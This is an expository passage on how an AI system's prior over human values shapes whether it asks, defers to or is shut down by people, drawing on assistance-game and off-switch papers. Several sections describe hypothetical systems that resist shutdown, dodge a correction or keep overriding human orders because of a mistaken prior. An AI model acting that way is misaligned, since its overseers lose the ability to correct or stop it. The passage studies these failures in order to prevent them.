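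The filter would fail if the designer defined the cookie as a file containing a human genome, even though only a superintelligence descended from something like us could easily produce one. In a small universe, nobody else has our DNA, so nobody else can make the cookie. In a universe large enough for others to share our DNA, so many civilisations would be asking for their own genomes that almost any plausible genome would satisfy one of them. A superintelligence that wanted to trade could then pick a plausible genome at random, so the filter would not select anyone in particular.

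The proposal therefore replaces a prior over human values with a prior over superintelligences. The system has to estimate which kinds exist, how often each arises and what each would want, even though it can never observe most of them. Bostrom's arithmetic also assumes that the unfriendly ones are indifferent to people on balance. If some were hostile, the same trade would give them influence over us.

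### Mixing value functions as a hedge

More generally, Bostrom suggests that designers who can't agree on one specification of human values could combine the leading candidates in a single value function, an approach he calls *utility diversification*. He compares this to mixing several priors about the physical world, which makes it less likely that a true hypothesis starts with zero probability.

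In his example, value depends on the number of duck-like things that exist, but nobody knows whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Picking one meaning at random gives a 50% chance of a worthless result. A system that values both could look for something that walks and quacks like a duck, and so come close to the best result under either meaning.

Mixing works best if a small share of the available resources can satisfy human values. Suppose a system maximizes the sum of two components, with human values contributing at most 1% of the highest possible score and paperclips the other 99%. If a single galaxy satisfies human values completely, the system will set one aside for people, because it loses only about one part in 10¹¹ of its paperclips. But if each extra galaxy adds the same amount of human value, as it does for a utilitarian who wants as many happy minds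 as possible, a galaxy spent on paperclips adds 99 times as much to the score, so people would get nothing. Bostrom accepts that the case for mixing is weaker for values of this kind, and he warns against including any component that might be evil.

Another important difference from priors is that data do not correct a mixture of value functions. Bostrom says that a mixture of priors does little harm because a superintelligence can gather enough data to correct it. But a system given a mixture of value functions already treats the mixture as its goal, so a mistaken component keeps its weight for as long as the system runs.

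## How much does the prior change what the system does?

The prior matters most when a system has to act before it has seen much evidence. Its effect then depends on whether the system can ask someone first, how much time, effort or money asking would take, and whether the answer could change the decision.

The usual model of this situation is the assistance game, introduced earlier, where the shared reward function depends on something only the human knows, written $\theta$. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a version in which the human acts first at each step, and the robot sees her action before it responds. Together they try to maximise

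$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the human's and robot's actions, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the values of $\theta$ in the prior, so two robots with different priors can both play optimally and still behave differently. Exact solutions usually take too long to compute, and much of what researchers know comes from small cases.

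### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies one of the smallest cases. A robot is considering an act that is worth $U$ to a human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can go ahead without her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

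If the human always allows good acts and stops bad ones, proposing an act yields its value $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of this payoff is at least as high as the average of $U$, which the robot gets by acting without asking, and at least 0, which it gets by doing nothing. So the robot never does worse on average by deferring to her, and it does strictly better if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. This holds for any prior, but only because asking her doesn't reduce the payoff.

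Suppose instead that asking loses 1 point and the act is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth $20p - 10$. Asking is worth $10p - 1$, because the human allows the act only when it is good.

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Ask first | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −9 | −0.5 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | Ask |
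| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0 | Act |

The robot consults someone when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, acts when $p$ is higher, and does nothing when $p$ is lower. Before any evidence arrives, $p$ is the prior, so the designer's choice of prior determines whether the robot consults anyone.

The prior has the same effect in the five-person example. A question that reveals the right candidate is still worth 4 points if each person gets equal weight, but it is worth 3.33 if each distinct value function does and 4.75 if each camp does. If asking the question meant losing 4.5 points, only the system that weights the two camps equally would ask it.

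The value of asking falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the human never errs. Asking then gains 4.0 points over the best the robot could do alone if the curve's mean is 0, 0.83 if it is 10, 0.085 if it is 20, and 0.004 if it is 30. At a mean of 30, almost any inconvenience would be enough to stop the robot from asking.

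A designer could make the prior very wide so that the robot always has a reason to ask, but this would make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a designer who knows from market research how $U$ varies among her customers. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the facts. Exaggerating the uncertainty increased its incentive to wait, but the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

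### When the human's answer may be wrong

People press the wrong button, mishear questions and say what they think others want to hear. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $10(p - \varepsilon) - 1$. The robot then asks only if $p$ is between $0.1 + \varepsilon$ and $0.9 - \varepsilon$. At an error rate of 10%, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.8. Sometimes we want the robot to rely less on a human who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

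*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that the effect of such errors depends strongly on the prior. In its example, an AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice and can ask her first, with no penalty for asking. The table gives two uniform priors over the booking's value to her.

| Rob's prior | Booking at once | Asking, if Alice never misleads | Rob asks if the chance of a misleading answer is below |
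|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |

With the second prior, Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. If he thinks she misreports her wishes one time in fifty, he books it without asking.

Neth concludes more broadly that a correct prior is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function. This weakens one attraction of making a system uncertain about human values, which was that the system would defer to people without anyone having to write down the right reward function. Once answers can mislead, a system with a strange prior may not defer. In an example Neth adapts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system is so confident about a plan to stop climate change that it carries the plan out without asking, and the sky turns permanently orange.

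The argument for asking also assumes that the system has a single prior. Neth points out that agents which use imprecise probabilities and dislike unknown odds sometimes prefer not to receive information, even when it is free. A designer who chose a set of priors to express her ignorance might therefore get a system that was less likely to ask.

### How fast evidence overrides a prior

Evidence can quickly reverse even a confident prior. Suppose the prior favours one candidate over another by 99 to 1, and each observation is three times as likely under the second. Four observations multiply the second candidate's odds by 81, which isn't quite enough. A fifth brings the multiplier to 243, and the second candidate becomes the favourite by about 2.5 to 1. In general, the number of observations needed is

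$$n > \frac{\log(\text{prior odds})}{\log(\text{likelihood ratio})}$$

| Prior odds against the right candidate | Observations needed if each favours it 3 to 1 | If each favours it 1.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 5 | 49 |
| A million to 1 | 13 | 145 |
| 10³⁰ to 1 | 63 | 725 |

The evidence needed to overcome a prior grows with the logarithm of its odds, so a far worse prior needs only modestly more evidence. Weak evidence is a bigger obstacle. Under the exponential formula for noisy choices, B and C make such similar predictions that overturning odds of 99 to 1 between them would take about 970 choices between X and Y. The delay does little harm here because both rank Z first.

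These calculations assume that the system keeps receiving evidence. A robot that is 95% sure its act is good doesn't ask in the one-off case above, and if acting gives it no evidence about what the human thinks, it will never find out if it was wrong. If it expects to face the same decision 100 times, however, a single question is worth far more, and it should ask whenever $p$ is between 0.001 and 0.999. A poor prior is therefore most dangerous in rare or irreversible decisions, where the system has little reason to expect to use an answer again.

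### When the right candidate has a probability of zero

If the prior gives a value function zero probability, no evidence can raise that probability. The system usually becomes more and more confident in whichever remaining candidate predicts the evidence best, even if that candidate is a bad guide to what the person wants.

Suppose a system has three candidate value functions, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but its principal ranks Y first, X second and Z third. It asks her to choose between each pair of options, and she always answers correctly. A predicts two of her three answers, while B and C each predict one. If the system assumes she makes a mistake one time in ten, its probability for A rises from 60% to 93% after one round of questions and to 99% after two. It then gives her X and treats her repeated choice of Y over X as a mistake.

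*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a system that can modify itself might come to misinterpret people's corrections after deployment. To score better on a narrow goal, it could drop distinctions that seem redundant, including ones it would need to represent consent or deception. Corrections about consent or deception would then look like noise or isolated exceptions.

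If A were right, about one in ten of the principal's answers should look like a mistake, but one in three does. A system that compared these rates could detect that something was missing from its list, although Bayes' rule alone would not make it compare them.

### When no evidence can separate the candidates

Even when the prior includes the right value function, observing behaviour can't make it more probable relative to a rival that predicts exactly the same behaviour, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares two such candidates to general relativity and a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. A physicist could use either theory because they make the same predictions, but a system that acted on the wrong account of someone's preferences might harm that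 person.

A comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps she would rather not, but can't wake up without it. One could equally explain her not taking heroin as a mistake, on the grounds that she would want it if she tried it. A system that believed this would have a reason to give her heroin.

Suppose a robot could lock the coffee away, which is worth +10 points if the woman would rather not drink it and −10 if she enjoys it. If both accounts of what she wants predict the same behavior and the same answer to every question, asking her loses a point and teaches the robot nothing, so there is no longer a middle range of priors in which it consults her. It locks the coffee away if its prior probability that she would rather not drink it is above 1/2, and it would make the same decision after watching her for thirty years.

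Another commenter points out that if an agent's goals depend on which of two such theories is true, it will make sacrifices to stop anyone from changing its prior, even though the change would not affect any of its predictions. For example, a robot that was confident the woman wanted to give up coffee would have a reason to resist a designer who tried to correct it.

### Experiments with good and bad priors

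Ramachandran and Amir made an early comparison of priors in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They inferred reward functions from the behaviour of simulated agents in environments with 10 to 1,000 states. In their first test, they drew the true rewards from a bell curve but gave the program a uniform prior. The program still recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier method that returned a single best reward function. The earlier method also relied on a prior, though implicitly. They proved that when the agent's full policy is known and optimal, the method is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards close to zero.

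Their second test used adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir captured this with what physicists call an Ising prior, which links each state's reward to those of its neighbours. With this prior, the system recovered the rewards significantly better than with a uniform or bell-curve prior, both of which treated every state as independent. Together, the two tests suggest that getting the exact shape of a prior wrong may do little harm, but that ignoring how values are related makes the system learn them less accurately. However, the evidence comes from artificial games whose structure the researchers knew.

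*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. In the simulations, the robot had ten possible actions, and the human judged each one by ten features. The robot had to infer the weights she gave those features from her orders, some of which were mistaken. When its model of her was right, the robot did better than one that obeyed blindly, because it learned to recognise her mistakes.

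They then gave the robot the wrong list of features. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it should have but still did better than a robot that always obeys. With features missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose a delivery robot judges three routes only by their length, and its owner orders it to take the middle one because there is a dangerous dog on the shortest. No preference about length makes the middle route best, so the robot will override her however often she repeats the order. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a later dissertation, calls this persistent misalignment because the robot goes on making such errors indefinitely.

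Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. Their robot used *maximum likelihood*, picking the weights that made the human's orders most probable, without any prior. Such a robot should agree with almost any first order it receives, because some set of weights usually makes that order best. So the researchers had it obey the first ten orders and count how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to do the same. If agreement was poor, it kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

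This simple test doesn't work for a robot that starts from a prior, because a strong prior can lead it to reject a sensible first order. Such a robot is also more sensitive to wrong assumptions about how often people err, since those determine how much weight it gives the evidence relative to the prior. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that the theoretically optimal robot may be a worse choice than a cruder one. That advice suits a designer who has little confidence in her prior, though her robot would receive its first order without the information a good prior could have provided.

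Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculated what happens when the reward function contains a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) The robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code that makes it believe the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it chooses the risky act whatever the human says.

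One game in twenty therefore ends with a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No game can gain more than 2, so the average is negative and the human would be better off without the robot. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it. If the designer hard-codes obedience, the human can order the safe act and shut down any robot that heads for the risky one, which brings the average to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the command works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

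Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure as the sign error. He argues that a designer has a better chance of verifying one small shutdown module than an entire prior. A robot has a reason to obey only if its prior allows for the particular way it is wrong. Carey built the games by hand and invented the one-in-ten error rate, but this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

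### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a fairly mild prior can make a robot impossible to correct in time. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the human simply places a block where it is useful. Someone who wants the first shape will always choose the side, while someone who wants the second will choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the first shape is $b$, a block at the side raises its probability to

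$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below 1/2 whenever $b$ is below 1/3. So if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, a human who wants the first cannot get it built. If she places her block at the side, the robot puts its own on top. If she places hers on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape and completes it. If the two goals had called for the same actions, her move would not have changed the robot's beliefs.

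The remedy is for the robot to assume that the human chooses her move partly to inform it. Someone who wants the second shape loses nothing by starting on top, so starting on the side clearly signals the first. If the human reasons perfectly, her one move overrides any prior that doesn't rule out her goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in every game where people can signal each goal without sacrificing anything.

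This result depends on people using the signal. Suppose 90% of users want the second shape, and each correctly placed block scores 1 point while each wrong one loses 1. If users place blocks without thinking about signals, the ordinary robot scores 1.8 points on average and the one that looks for signals scores 1.1, because it misreads half of those who want the second shape. If everyone signals, it scores the full 2. In another assistance game, from the dissertation on principals and agents, strategies based on a code similarly did arbitrarily badly if the robot decoded actions differently from how the human encoded them. The new method therefore makes the prior over goals less important by relying more on the robot's model of how people communicate, which may not fit new users of a household robot.

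Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, treat a person's stated preferences as messages the robot learns from. They prove that if people make mistakes, a robot will stay under human supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about their values. A program that outputs a single best guess, as standard neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition. They also consider a person who can't compare two options but has to choose anyway. She may choose differently each time, so the robot interprets her inconsistency as error and has less reason to defer to her.

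Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of value on other matters can outweigh it. In the case where the act is worth +10 or −10, a robot told to stop would then stop even if it put $p$ at 0.999. This resembles Carey's hard-coded command. The prior would no longer affect whether the robot stopped when told to, but it would still determine everything the robot did before then.

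### Does deference end when learning is complete?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the human is the only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose that reading her old emails would lower the payoff by half a point, and that asking her a question would provide the same information but lower it by a full point. The robot would read the emails. Once it had learned everything worth learning, it would have no reason to consult her again. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

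Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection, which comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with an absurd example. An AI system thinks people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts on the blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. Supporters of assistance games expect it to let them, because people know better than it does which of the three they want. But judged by its own goals, the system does better if it resists, finds out which colour and object people prefer, and makes that.

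Russell, whose centre at Berkeley developed assistance games, replied that such a system must have started with a prior that gave every other human wish a probability of zero. He saw this as the old problem of a fixed, wrong objective. He added that if the prior excluded people's true values but included others only 0.1% different, people might still get 99.9% of the value they could have had, and probably far more than they would get on their own. He also doubted that resisting to "keep observing" would always be harmless, and thought the system should ask permission for that too.

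Yudkowsky answered that a system stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule people currently know how to state, the system's average utility function at that point will be far from human values. Even if someone found a rule that led to the right values, the system still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

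One can defend assistance games by treating a bad prior and deference as separate problems. If the prior gives the true value function a positive probability, and the evidence can identify it, a fully updated system that refuses to shut down will usually be right that shutting down would be bad for people. Better reasoning should make its mistakes rarer. On this view, the paperclip example shows only that a prior must not exclude the truth, and every approach to alignment fails if its designers make a bad enough error.

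This defence leaves out the hardest part, which is that the prior may be wrong or the evidence may leave people's values undetermined. Many researchers want a working off switch precisely because they expect one of these problems. Uncertainty about values can't replace a learning procedure that eventually gets the right answer, because a fully updated system acts on whatever answer the procedure gives. The uncertainty could still be useful for a while. If systems still have much to learn, people may be able to keep improving the priors as the systems become more capable.

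The defence is right that a system with a good prior should sometimes overrule a mistaken human. But a designer has to allow for the chance that the prior is bad, and trusting a bad prior can lose much more than deferring when the prior is good. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that each of its acts is worth +10 rather than −10, asking carries no penalty, and people answer wrongly 5% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, it averages 9.8 points per act by acting alone and 9.4 by deferring. If only 60% of the acts are in fact good, it averages 2 by acting alone and 5.5 by deferring. Letting the robot decide therefore gains 0.4 points per act if its prior is good and loses 3.5 if its prior is this far off, so the designer should prefer a robot that defers if she thinks the chance of such a bad prior is more than about 10%. The robot can't allow for that chance itself, because it is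 already 99% sure that each act is good.
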